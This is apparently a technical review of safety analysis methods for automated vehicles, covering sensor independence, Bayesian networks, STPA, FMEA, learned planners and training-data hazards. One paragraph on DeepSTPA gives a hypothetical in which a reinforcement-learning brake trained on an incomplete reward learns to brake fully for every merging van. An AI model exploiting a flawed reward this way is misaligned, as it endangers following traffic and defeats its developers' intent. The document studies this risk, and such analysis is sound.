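Testing the system as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so assuming independence reduces the testing by a factor of 100. But those 1,000 encounters can hardly test the assumption. If some type of object made two sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000, the true probability would be ten times the estimate, and there would still be about a 90% chance that the test included no such case.

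Stationary objects might be of this type, since according to the framework both radar and lidar sometimes fail to distinguish them from the background. Even a weak influence can matter if several sensors share it, so the framework recommends keeping such influences in the model.

Training data can be a shared cause too. Suppose that 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, that the images used to train both networks contain no wheelchair users, and that each network misses 90% of them. This group alone produces joint misses in 0.81% of encounters, over three times the 0.25% from the AND formula. BMW's framework calls for training the radar, lidar and camera channels on independent datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. This helps only if the datasets have different gaps, and datasets that two separate fleets collected in summer, for example, will both lack snow.

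### From a crash target to a missed frame

Successive frames from one sensor pose the same problem as two sensors looking at one object. The tracker bridges short gaps, so a crash requires a run of many misses during one encounter. Such a run is extremely unlikely if the frames are independent.

Salay and colleagues examined this as part of their linking argument, which connects a limit on crashes for the whole vehicle to a miss rate that developers can measure on single frames. For each dangerous situation and each pattern of misses that could cause a crash in it, they set

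P(crash) = P(crash | situation, pattern) × P(pattern | situation) × P(situation)

The vehicle team supplies the last factor. Only the middle factor depends directly on the perception network, and the developers divide it further by conditions such as crowded streets. A separate term covers crashes outside the listed situations.

The worked example is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar-based detector that processes 10 frames per second. The tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and simulation showed that braking must then be interrupted for about five more frames to cause a crash. The detector must therefore miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames, out of at most 55 during the approach. In tests on 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes, it missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2%, and Salay and colleagues used an upper confidence limit of 6.7%. If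 frames are independent, the probability of 14 or more misses is

∑ C(55, k) · 0.067ᵏ · 0.933⁵⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

For crowded scenes, the corresponding figure is 2.06 × 10⁻³. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of all scenes but account for almost 90% of the combined limit, which is about 10⁻⁴ per approach. The detector missed only 4.5% of vehicles in crowded scenes, no worse than elsewhere, but the test set contained just 67 crowded frames, so the upper confidence limit is 11%. Testing on more crowded frames might lower the estimated risk without any change to the detector.

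Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped vehicle at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. A car travelling at 40 km/h would make 80 approaches an hour, so the limit would permit a crash about every 125 hours. That is far too often for a real car, but the calculation is deliberately cautious in several places. For example, it counts every approach with 14 misses as a crash, even if the misses are scattered and the tracker would bridge them.

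Assuming that frames are independent can underestimate the risk. Salay and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for errors caused by rain or snow, but not for those caused by a reflective car body, which interferes with the lidar in every frame. They also expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in a thousand went undetected in every frame, this alone would add 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the combined limit, but would raise the miss rate per frame by only about 0.1 percentage points. Salay and colleagues propose using different formulas for typical and unusual cars.

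### Replacing the gates with a causal Bayesian network

The fog example is already a small Bayesian network. It has three variables, with arrows from fog to each channel, and

P(fog, miss 1, miss 2) = P(fog) × P(miss 1 | fog) × P(miss 2 | fog)

In a larger network, the joint probability is likewise the product of each variable's probability conditional on the variables whose arrows point to it. An AND gate is a special case in which the conditional probabilities are all 0 or 1. The network is causal if every arrow runs from a cause to its effect. An analyst can then calculate P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y if someone set X to x, by deleting the arrows into X.

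Gansch and colleagues modelled a perception system with two sensors and a fusion step that combines their results. They first drew a fault tree in the manner of Zeller, with four triggering conditions as independent basic events. Small or hidden objects impair the first sensor, and dense traffic and distant objects impair the second. In the Bayesian network, dense traffic and small size also make it more likely that the object is hidden, so traffic density affects both sensors. The conditions can have more than two states, such as "largely", "partly" and "none" for occlusion. If both sensors miss an object, the system still has a 5% chance of detecting it, whereas a perfect AND gate would treat the miss as certain.

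Two measures from fault tree analysis show how the choice of model affects the results. Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the probability of a missed object changes with the probability of a condition. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the probability of a miss would fall if the condition never occurred.

| Measure and model | Small object | Occlusion | Dense traffic | Distant object |
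|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance (× 10⁻⁴), fault tree | 3.78 | 3.36 | 2.94 | 3.92 |
| Birnbaum importance (× 10⁻⁴), Bayesian network | 3.12 | 4.39 | 3.35 | 3.52 |
| Risk reduction worth, fault tree | 2.8 | 1.4 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Risk reduction worth, Bayesian network | 1.50 | 1.33 | 3.59 | 2.31 |

On the first measure, occlusion ranks third in the tree and first in the network. The infinite values occur because, in the tree, the second sensor misses an object only when traffic is dense and the object is distant, so removing either condition eliminates every joint miss. This is partly a weakness of this particular tree, since adding a basic event for misses without a known trigger would have made these values finite.

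The causal calculation also gives a more realistic estimate of what a remedy would achieve. Unhidden objects are missed less often, partly because they also tend to be larger and to appear in lighter traffic. Based on correlation alone, eliminating occlusion would cut misses by a factor of 2.49, but the calculation with the do-operator gives 1.97. The analysis uses combinations of conditions instead of cut sets. For example, a miss is 32 times as likely when traffic is dense and the object is largely hidden as when traffic is light and the object is unhidden.

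The shared cause makes little difference to the overall miss rate. The published probability tables imply that both sensors miss an object in 0.0193% of cases, compared with 0.0183% if their misses were independent, a difference of about 6%. The difference is small because, in Gansch and colleagues' breakdown, 82% of the total effect of dense traffic comes through the second sensor alone, 2% through occlusion alone, and the rest through both paths acting together. For this system, an AND gate with correct average miss rates would have been accurate enough for estimating the total, but not for deciding which condition to address first.

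The probabilities do not come from a real perception system, and Gansch and colleagues leave validation with real data to future work. The example therefore shows that the method can be carried out and can change a ranking, but it does not show that the method predicts a real car's failures better than a fault tree does.

### Assumptions behind the arrows

Arguably, the Bayesian network only replaces one set of unproven assumptions with another. Experts draw the arrows, and when they leave one out, they assume that one variable has no direct effect on another. In Gansch and colleagues' model, traffic density is the only cause that the two sensors share, and there is no variable for rain. Suppose that rain falls in 10% of encounters and makes each sensor five times as likely to miss an object, while the average miss rates stay the same. Joint misses would then be about 73% more frequent than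 the model predicts, a much larger error than the 6% from ignoring traffic density.

Estimating the probabilities is also demanding. A fault tree needs one number per basic event, while a variable with four causes of three states each needs a separate estimate for each of the 81 combinations, some of which may be rare in the data. Gansch and colleagues prefer to estimate the probabilities from data because expert judgement is prone to bias, but expert judgement may be the only option for rare combinations.

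The objection about omitted causes is correct, but Bayesian networks still have two advantages over fault trees. Any fault tree can be converted into a Bayesian network, so the network never has to assume more independence than the tree, and it can assume less. Its assumptions are also easier to test one by one. If traffic density is the only shared cause, then among scenes with the same traffic density, the first sensor should be no more likely to miss an object when the second misses it. In the rain example it would be more likely to, and the developers would know that a variable is missing. This test requires enough joint misses. Two sensors that each miss 5% of objects would produce 25 joint misses in 10,000 trials if they were independent and about 160 in the fog example, but sensors as reliable as those in BMW's example might produce none.

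The objection is stronger when developers want to predict the effect of a remedy. The directions of the arrows affect predictions of what would happen if someone brightened the images or changed the traffic density, although they do not affect the calculated probability that both sensors miss an object, as long as the joint probabilities are the same. Correlations alone often cannot establish these directions. Some are obvious, since a missed detection cannot make the street darker. Others may require an experiment in which engineers change one condition and hold the rest constant.

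In BMW's framework, engineers combine a fault tree with an event tree early in development, when they have only assumptions and data from previous projects. This gives them a first estimate of the risk and of how much data they will need. As test results arrive, they model the system in more detail with Bayesian networks. To choose the variables for these networks, they vary conditions on a test track, such as the car's speed and the position of an obstacle, and keep those that noticeably affect the sensors.

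## Analysing learned planners

The errors analysed so far were perception errors, which a tester can find by comparing a network's output with a labelled image. The planner comes next. It uses the object list, map and route to compute a trajectory, a series of positions for the car to reach at set times over the next few seconds. Motion control software steers and brakes to follow the trajectory, and the planner computes a new one several times a second. Some developers use a neural network for planning too, trained on recordings of human drivers or by trial and error in simulation.

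### Why a planner is harder to analyse than a detector

Distance from a human driver's path is a poor criterion of failure for a planner. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway. Twenty metres ahead, a van doing 90 km/h starts to move across from the slow lane. The fast lane is free, so a good driver might either brake gently or change lanes. If the driver in a test recording changed lanes and the planner brakes, the planned path ends about 3.5 metres to the side of the recorded one, although both are safe. A path halfway between them would be closer to the recording but would leave the car straddling the lane marking.

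A trajectory's safety also depends on what the van does next. The car is closing at 5 m/s and must brake at 5²/(2 × 10) = 1.25 m/s² to match the van's speed before the gap shrinks to 10 metres. If the van driver brakes at 2 m/s², the car needs 3.25 m/s², and if it kept to 1.25 m/s² it would hit the van after about 3.2 seconds. The planner may well output the same trajectory in both cases, because the van driver has not yet braked.

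Each trajectory also changes the planner's next input. If the car slows down, the van driver will probably complete the merge, and if it keeps its speed, he may pull back. A detector can be tested on recorded images because it cannot affect them, but a recorded drive shows only how the van driver reacted to whoever was driving at the time. Testing the planner's own choices requires a simulation or a test track, and simulated drivers may behave differently from real ones.

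### Guide words for a trajectory

An analyst can still apply guide words to a trajectory, much as Molloy and McDermid did for perception. The table does this for the van, assuming the planner must deliver a trajectory every 0.1 seconds and the team permits braking at up to 3 m/s².

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible effect | Can a tester recognise the failure from the trajectory? |
|---|---|---|---|
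| None | No new trajectory arrives | Car follows the old one towards the van | Yes, by checking the 0.1-second deadline |
| Late | Planned braking starts too late | Hard braking or a collision | Yes, if the van keeps its speed: braking must start within 1.1 seconds |
| Wrong direction | Path leads into the van | Side collision | Yes, given a prediction of the van's path |
| Too much | Car brakes at 7 m/s² | Following car hits it from behind | No: full braking is right if the van is about to stop |
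| Inconsistent over time | Successive trajectories alternate between braking and changing lanes | Car does neither in time | No: changing the plan is right if the van turns back |

Only the first test works without an assumption about the van. A team can write such an assumption into the requirement, for example that each trajectory must stay clear of a van that brakes at up to 2 m/s². Covering a van that brakes at 6 m/s² would require the car to plan to brake at 7.25 m/s² at every such merge, which would endanger the traffic behind it.

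That much caution is unnecessary, because the planner can revise the trajectory a moment later. Judging the whole encounter, as with the stop signs, makes more sense. If the gap falls below 10 metres in 12 of 1,000 simulated merges, "lets the gap fall below 10 metres" is a failure mode with a measured rate of 1.2% for that mix of simulated van drivers.

Simulation can also test for "too much". The tester can repeat the same merge with gentler braking, and if the car still keeps its distance, the original braking was excessive. For "inconsistent over time", the tester can make the car follow its first plan and check whether that would have been safer. There is still no pass criterion for the choice between braking and changing lanes when both are safe, and that choice does not belong in the failure mode column.

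### The four steps of STPA

STPA starts from the control loop instead of a part that could fail. Thomas (2025), one of its developers, sets out four steps, which look like this for the van:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analyst names the losses to prevent, here injuries, and the hazards that lead to them, here a car that is too close to another vehicle.
2. Model the control structure. The planner sends trajectories to motion control, which operates the brakes and steering, and the sensors return information about the result.
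3. Identify unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because a controller does not provide it, provides it in the wrong situation, provides it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, the planner might stop braking before the car has matched the van's speed.
4. Identify loss scenarios. The analyst asks how each unsafe action could come about, including when every component works as specified.

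In step 2, the analyst has to decide where other traffic belongs in the control structure. *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4* (Yang, Di and colleagues) includes it in the process that the car controls, because the car's actions can change other drivers' behaviour. The analysis then covers the van driver's reactions.

The third step yields much the same entries as the guide words, and the main difference appears in the fourth. Suppose the van starts to merge and the car brakes. The van driver hesitates and moves back, so the planner returns the car to its original speed. The driver then tries again, but the gap is now smaller. The detector reported the van correctly, each trajectory suited the scene at the time, and motion control followed it exactly. An FMEA might list this under "inconsistent over time", which would lead the analyst to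 look for a cause inside the planner, but the danger comes from how the car and the van driver react to each other.

Two controllers in the same car can also conflict. For example, the planner starts to move into the fast lane, and a separate emergency braking system then brakes for the van, leaving the car slow and halfway across the lane marking. Both systems meet their specifications. An experienced FMEA team might think of this case, but the worksheet does not prompt them to, because each row starts with one element that fails to meet its requirement.

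If the van is automated too, its planner may come from another manufacturer. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) considers vehicles that must work together even though different companies may have designed them. Neither company's FMEA would normally include the other's planner.

Annex E of ISO/PAS 8800, the STPA example mentioned earlier, is five pages long and, like Annex F, contains no requirements. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the example goes through the four STPA steps and then covers measures to reduce the problems found. Causal scenarios and measures take up most of it. A supplier who follows the example needs the vehicle team's help with the first step, because the losses and hazards concern the whole vehicle.

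### STPA compared with FMEA and fault trees

The main argument for STPA is that many accidents happen without any part failing. In an introduction to the method, Thomas (2020) says it can help anticipate causes such as flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems. All three matter for a planner, whose safety depends on assumptions about other drivers.

Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim in the *STPA Handbook*. They write that in every comparison with fault trees, FMEA-type methods, event trees and HAZOP, analysts using STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods had found, and many more. Lecture slides by Kim describe one such comparison, in which the Japanese space agency JAXA tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft. The analysts found everything in the existing fault tree and further scenarios involving design flaws, software errors and hazardous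 interactions.

STPA's own developers make the claim about all comparisons. A longer list of scenarios is also not necessarily better, since some may be very unlikely or harmless in practice. STPA does not separate these from the rest. It is a worst-case method in which the analyst assumes that an unsafe control action will lead to the hazard, so it treats a scenario that occurs once in ten merges the same as one that occurs once in ten million.

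Fault trees are much better here, because a team can work backwards from a tolerable probability of a collision. An FMEA assigns ratings, however rough, and links each cause to a control, so an assessor can check whether someone has dealt with that cause. STPA also provides some of this traceability, because its analysts label each unsafe action with the hazards it can lead to. An FMEA row is still easier to compare with the thousands of rows the company already has for its other parts.

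Assessors in the car industry have also had more practice with FMEA than with STPA, though STPA is no longer new there. VDA describes STPA in the same volume as FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP, and MIT's list of standards includes an SAE recommended practice for using it on safety-critical automotive systems. *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whole vehicles at the carmaker BYD.

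STPA does not guarantee a complete analysis either. Thomas's 2025 presentation proposes a more formal way of building scenarios, the fourth step of STPA, partly because new practitioners may get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps. If the results of this step depend on who carries it out, two teams may produce quite different lists of scenarios for the same planner.

It seems best to use STPA to look for interactions and then transfer the results to FMEA and fault trees. The hesitating van driver could become an FMEA row for the encounter, with a rate measured in simulation, and the conflict between the planner and the emergency brake could become a branch of a fault tree. This takes more work than either method alone, but it lets a team rank the scenarios that STPA reveals.

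### Published analyses of automated and learned control

*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) treats the trajectory as a control action of a fully automated car. One unsafe action occurs when the driving platform provides no valid trajectory while the car is going too fast on a highway. In one causal scenario, lost communication leads to wrong signals from a remote server. The resulting constraint is that the platform must receive correct data from the server without delay. This is useful, but it concerns the planner's input. The example does not define what makes a trajectory valid, which is the hard part for a learned planner.

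Yang and colleagues used STPA to analyse a highway pilot, a system that drives on motorways while the user stays ready to take over. Their control structure has a strategic controller for the destination, a tactical one for manoeuvres and an operational one for following the trajectory. They identified 13 system-level hazards and 24 control flows, and listed unsafe actions such as steering or braking too much, too little, too early or too late in unplanned situations. They called the tactical controller the most critical for safety, but counted control flows only for the other two. They also stopped after the third step, before the search for loss scenarios, where STPA would add the most.

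Neither analysis depends on how the controller was built. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often automated vehicles. All but two modelled only the system in operation. The paper's extension, DeepSTPA, adds both the network's development and its individual layers to the control structure.

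The method was tried on an automatic emergency brake controlled by a network trained by reinforcement learning. During this training, the network tries out actions, usually in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to increase a numerical reward defined by the developers. One unsafe action in the analysis is a developer writing an incomplete reward function. For example, if the reward penalised collisions but not unnecessary braking, the network might learn to brake fully for every merging van. An ordinary STPA of the finished car would show that the brake can act wrongly, but the control structure used in that analysis would not include the developer who wrote the reward function.

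At the layer level, Qi and colleagues list a filter that is too large and extracts too little information from the input. They also list a gap between the network's estimate of the best achievable reward and the true value. Both are causes rather than actions, and entering them as unsafe actions blurs a distinction that also matters in an FMEA. The resulting requirements, such as more varied training data and additional reward signals, are general advice on training and don't specify how well the brake must work.

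Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA identifies hazards and causes "comprehensively" where STPA does so "partially", but that it is very time-consuming and difficult. These are their own ratings, and they don't report how many hazards each method found. A larger control structure will almost inevitably produce more entries. The example shows that an analyst can include training decisions in STPA, as is also possible with datasets, but it doesn't show that the additional entries make the brake safer.

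A single network that turns camera images directly into trajectories produces no object list, so an analyst cannot tell whether it failed to detect a van or detected the van but misjudged its path. The FMEA rows for detection and planning then merge into one, and a fault tree has no separate events for them.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, respond to this problem by dividing the task into phases instead of dividing the network. They tested a simulated delivery drone, trained by reinforcement learning, separately on take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For obstacle avoidance, they identified four unsafe actions: the drone does not avoid an obstacle, avoids one that is not there, reacts too late, or reacts too weakly. They then varied the wind and the arrangement of trees.

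| Wind speed | Success rate in avoiding the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In calm air, the drone passed a single tree on all 20 flights but sometimes came closer than the required 0.25 metres. A success rate alone would not have shown this, but in STPA, flying too close is a hazard even if the drone hits nothing. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures in wind to corrections that were too weak or too strong. This does not explain why the corrections were wrong, and they acknowledge that their method finds correlations between conditions and failures but gives only limited insight into causes.

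They conclude that the drone is safe in wind of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training. If the 95% success rate at that speed also comes from 20 flights, there was one failure, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 22% at 95% confidence. They added wind to the training and increased the penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but have not yet published the results. The same approach could divide a car's motorway drive into following, merging and leaving, though other drivers' behaviour is harder to vary systematically than wind.

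### A wrong trajectory that starts with perception

A planner can also produce a dangerous trajectory because another component allowed it to operate in the wrong place. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a function that steers the car while the driver supervises with hands off the wheel. The function may operate only on certain roads, such as motorways with clear lane markings. An AI perception module determines whether the car is on such a road.

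In one scenario, the car is on a road that runs beside a motorway and is similar to it. The module wrongly locates the car on the motorway, the car offers the function, and the driver accepts. The car then computes an incorrect trajectory, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm first rate this hazard under ISO 26262. They give severity, exposure and controllability a middling 2 each, which results in a rating of "QM" (quality management). Under this rating, the standard assigns no safety integrity level to the function, and developers often take this to mean that the component needs no further safety analysis. ISO 21448, however, requires an assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with severity and controllability above zero. The researchers use a cause tree to trace the collision back to a hidden learning problem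 in the module. They recommend STPA, FMEA and fault trees among other methods for analysing AI models, but their worked example uses only the two risk assessments and the cause tree.

The result is a list of requirements for the module. It must compute a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds. The module must also be right at least 99% of the time under normal conditions, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

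Those last two limits are far apart. At five decisions a second, the module makes 180,000 decisions in ten hours, and a 1% error rate would mean 1,800 errors. Only the stricter limit matters, then, unless a long run of wrong decisions counts as one false classification. The requirement should state whether it does. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list as a proof of concept and suggest checking it against a target such as 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the module would meet that target only if no more than one false classification in a thousand led to an undesired event.

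## Tracing errors to the training data

The cause tree for the hands-off steering function ended at a hidden learning problem in the perception module. Developers cannot fix such a problem by editing the network's weights, because nobody knows which ones to change. They usually look for errors or gaps in the training data, such as a group of wrong labels or a missing type of scene, then correct the data and retrain the network.

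### What developers look for in a dataset

In the dataset analysis in Clause 11.4.3 of ISO/PAS 8800, developers trace each insufficiency to its root cause, then judge whether the insufficiency could violate an AI safety requirement. This judgment keeps the analysis manageable. For example, a lack of trams in the dataset matters for safety only if the car will drive in a city that has trams.

Under the requirements that Hawkins reproduces, developers must use the results to write dataset requirements that address the dangerous insufficiencies, and specify countermeasures to prevent or mitigate those insufficiencies. They must be able to trace these dataset requirements to the AI safety requirements, and to revise the dataset when cars on the road reveal new insufficiencies.

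The idea is slightly older than ISO/PAS 8800. In *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023), an issue of the Journal of System Safety, Carter, Chan and colleagues proposed a qualitative "data hazard analysis" of training sets to reduce the risk of "garbage in, garbage out".

In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025, revised April 2026), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at Qualcomm develop the ISO analysis into a framework for driving data. The researchers who analysed the steering function also work at Qualcomm. The framework's dataset requirements come partly from nine properties in ISO/PAS 8800. The examples below for completeness and independence come from the paper, and the others are invented.

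| Property | Example of a dataset that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Boxes cut off pedestrians' legs |
| Completeness | No images show night, although the car will drive at night |
| Correctness | Simulated rain looks unlike rain seen through the real camera |
| Independence | Successive frames of one video are in both the training and test sets |
| Integrity | A file conversion error has shifted some of the boxes |
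| Representativeness | A third of the images show snow, which rarely falls where the car will drive |
| Temporality | The images predate electric scooters |
| Traceability | No record shows which version of the dataset trained the network |
| Verifiability | A requirement for "enough" night images gives no number |

Abbaspour and colleagues also checked how well the publications behind well-known datasets document these properties. They found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability for the four real-world driving datasets they examined (KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open and DAIR-V2X). The evidence for accuracy, completeness and representativeness was only partial, because the publications describe the data as diverse or high-quality without reporting audited label error rates or coverage targets. The labels may still be good, but a developer who uses one of these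 datasets has to produce the missing evidence.

### Four methods applied to a dataset

The Qualcomm framework recommends safety analysis at three stages: when developers write the dataset requirements, when they design the dataset, and when they collect and label the data. It compares four methods. In the table, the stages and limits come from Abbaspour and colleagues, but the questions are invented.

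| Method | Stages | Stated limits | A question about pedestrians at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Requirements, design | Labour-intensive; qualitative | What if the dataset contains none, too few, or the wrong kind? |
| Fault tree | Design, implementation | Needs predefined hazards; complex | Which combinations of mistakes would leave them out? |
| FMEA or Process FMEA | Design, implementation | Extensive; misses interactions | What happens if annotators overlook people in dark images? |
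| STPA | Requirements, design | Depends on experts; produces many scenarios | Who decides to collect more night images, and on what information? |

HAZOP suits the requirements stage because the analyst needs only a description of the intended data. The analyst can use its guide words to identify that too few night images would be dangerous, but not to determine how many are enough.

A fault tree starts from a hazard that someone has already named. Suppose the top event is that the finished training set has almost no pedestrians on unlit roads. The cause could be that the collection routes avoid such roads (C), a filter discards dark frames (F), or annotators skip people they can barely see (L). Each of these leads to the top event only if nobody compares the finished dataset with the ODD (V). The minimal cut sets are therefore {C, V}, {F, V} and {L, V}. Since V appears in all of them, a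 reliable coverage check would protect against all three mistakes.

Abbaspour and colleagues list quantifying risk as a strength of fault trees, but risk is harder to quantify for training data than for hardware. A company builds a particular dataset only once, so it has no failure rate for a mistake such as planning the wrong data-collection routes.

FMEA gives more detail and helps a team set priorities, but it can miss combinations because it lists problems in separate rows. Suppose that 0.5% of the 200,000 labelled pedestrians in a dataset appear at night and 1% use wheelchairs. A team might consider each share tolerable, but if the two are independent, only about ten pedestrians are wheelchair users at night, and the table has no row for them.

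In STPA, the control loop can include the people who manage the data. For example, the test team might find that the network misses pedestrians at night, but the collection team never receives the results and keeps planning daytime drives. The labels are correct, so an FMEA of the labels would not reveal the problem.

These comparisons rest on judgement. Abbaspour and colleagues check and test dataset requirements in their case study, but they do not apply the four methods to one dataset and count the findings from each.

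### From a gap to a missed person, and back

Suppose a car must detect pedestrians by day and night. Its developers have 200,000 labelled pedestrians for training, but only 1,000 of them appear at night, because the drivers who collected the images mostly worked day shifts. The developers expect 15% of the car's encounters with pedestrians to happen at night.

An analyst working forward starts with that mismatch. Training reduces the average loss over all the examples, so the network can perform poorly on rare ones with little effect on that average. If it missed every night-time pedestrian, its miss rate on the training data would rise by at most half a percentage point. On the road, it would give a person at night a low score, the filter would drop the box, and the planner would receive no pedestrian to brake for. The analyst can therefore trace a plausible chain from day shifts to a collision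 before anyone has trained the network.

A test set from the same drives would hide the problem. If the network misses 3% of pedestrians by day and 15% at night, it would miss 3.06% of pedestrians in the test set, where only 0.5% appear at night, but 4.8% in the expected traffic.

Working backward from an error requires a better test set. Suppose testers make separate recordings of 1,000 pedestrians at night, and the network misses 150 of them. Before attributing the misses to the training data, the analyst checks that the 150 are pedestrians, since the test labels may be wrong too. She then divides the results by street lighting. The network misses 20 of 500 people (4%) on lit streets, hardly more than by day, and 130 of 500 (26%) on unlit roads.

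She then counts the training examples. Of the 1,000 pedestrians at night, 950 are on lit streets and only 50 on unlit roads. The collection plan shows that the few night drives all took place in the city centre, so the root cause is the choice of routes as well as the shift pattern.

The backward search made the diagnosis more precise. With the forward analysis alone, the team might have collected images of 10,000 more pedestrians under street lamps, where the network already works fairly well. But the backward search would have failed if nobody had recorded the lighting, or if the test images had come from the original drives. A random test sample from those drives would need 40,000 pedestrians to include ten on unlit roads, and the network would miss only two or three of those ten. Developers therefore need the forward analysis to find gaps that the training and test data share.

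### What a countermeasure looks like

A dataset requirement should specify what to collect, remove or correct. Hawkins gives five examples for the stop sign detector and explains how the team checked each one. The team started with about 52,000 images from German roads, although the car was meant for the United Kingdom.

| Data requirement | Concern | What the team found or did |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera | Relevance | A different camera, but with comparable performance and the same resolution |
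| DR2: all signs are signs found on UK roads | Relevance | Removed images with irrelevant German signs |
| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Accuracy | Trained the annotators and checked random samples |
| DR4: every sign has the same number of samples | Balance | Merged rare wildlife warning signs into one class; used fewer speed limit signs |
| DR5: samples cover every viable combination of the listed features | Completeness | Found too few images with heavy rain; added synthetic ones |

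These examples are useful because most lead to a definite action, though some of the actions do not fully solve the problem. Removing German signs satisfies DR2 but adds no images of signs found only in the United Kingdom, so DR2 needs a companion requirement that every relevant UK sign appear. Similarly, Hawkins notes that representative images should reflect where the camera sits on the car, but the reported check for DR1 compares only performance and resolution.

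For DR4, the team achieved balance partly by merging classes. This is reasonable if the car should respond in the same way to the merged signs, such as deer and cattle signs, but dangerous if the signs require different responses. Having equal numbers of examples also gives stop signs no more weight than parking signs, so a safety analysis might justify using unequal numbers.

DR5 is hard to satisfy because the six listed features allow 1,728 combinations, which makes 74,304 cases across the 43 classes of sign. The 52,000 images average fewer than one per case. The word "viable" excludes some combinations, but a team would probably still have to choose the most important ones. A simple mathematical model generated the fog, and generative AI produced the glare and rain. Random samples of the AI-generated images were then inspected.

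Checking a random sample of labels works well for common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no wrong labels. Reviewers must also look at whole images, because a sample of existing boxes will never include a sign that an annotator forgot to mark.

The Qualcomm examples are more numerical, and one requires at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all fully annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, and the team then knows that 1,500 images were never labelled. But 10,000 annotated images all taken at noon would pass. To close the gap on unlit roads, a volume requirement must also specify content, for example "at least 5,000 pedestrians on unlit roads, from at least 500 separate drives".

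Another Qualcomm requirement limits the occlusion of labelled pedestrians to 70%, so a dataset that includes someone 70.1% hidden fails. This limit may exclude labels that are mostly guesswork. But if the car must react to a child when only the head is visible above a parked car, the requirement itself creates a dataset insufficiency. The team should check every such limit against the safety requirements.

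### Errors in the labels

Many insufficiencies arise when people label images. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) examines how this happens in the car industry. Between October 2024 and April 2025, the researchers held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, including a carmaker, its suppliers and annotation specialists. They derived 18 types of error from about 50 hours of transcripts.

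| Dimension | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; missing feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; missing edge cases; selection bias; poor sensor synchronisation or calibration |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; wrong bounding box; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; errors driven by bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; ignorance of the data's purpose; poor hand-offs; limited review and logging; lack of common standards; misalignment between sensors |

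Some of the causes described in the interviews are ordinary. One company used a list of object classes from the United States that had no entry for trams. Annotators on another project did not know whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. A perception expert at an annotation company said that annotators should not have to read 140 pages of guidelines, and another interviewee reported that annotators approved automatic labels without checking them properly. If the labelling software overlooks people in dark clothes and the annotator approves its output, those people end up without boxes, and the network could learn the same error and treat them as background.

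Four practitioners then reviewed the list. The safety expert from a carmaker called it a "failure-mode catalogue" comparable to FMEA, because it could help a team trace a missed detection to a weakness in the data, review suppliers and train staff. An engineer from a supplier compared it to a checklist. Only the safety expert compared it to FMEA, although Saeeda and colleagues attribute that comparison to practitioners in general.

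Like the rows of an FMEA, the list helps a team notice problems it might overlook. But it has no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection, and one reviewer suggested adding a matrix of severity and probability. It also mixes failure modes, such as a wrong bounding box, with causes, such as insufficient guidance. A team could put these in separate columns in an FMEA of the labelling.

Saeeda and colleagues shortened their list of 64 codes by dropping those that came up three times or fewer. This favours frequently mentioned problems over rare ones that could be deadly, whereas an FMEA team would keep a rare error if its severity were high. The researchers discuss several of the less frequent problems separately, including skipped frames and annotator fatigue.

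The study is good evidence that these errors occur and of what practitioners believe causes them. The interviewees also said that the errors make networks less reliable, but nobody measured by how much. Saeeda and colleagues call for quantitative studies to do this.

### Testing whether the data caused the error

The analyst who found few training examples and many misses on unlit roads has found a correlation. The lack of examples is a plausible cause of the misses, but so is the darkness. Camera images of unlit roads contain more noise and less detail, so the network might miss the same people even after training on a million examples. Because the lack of examples and the lack of light occur together, counting images cannot separate their effects.

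The most direct test is to fill the gap in the training data and retrain the network, with a control to rule out that any extra data would have helped. In a hypothetical experiment, developers train three versions of the network the same way and test them on the same 500 pedestrians on unlit roads.

| Training data | Missed on unlit roads |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 26% |
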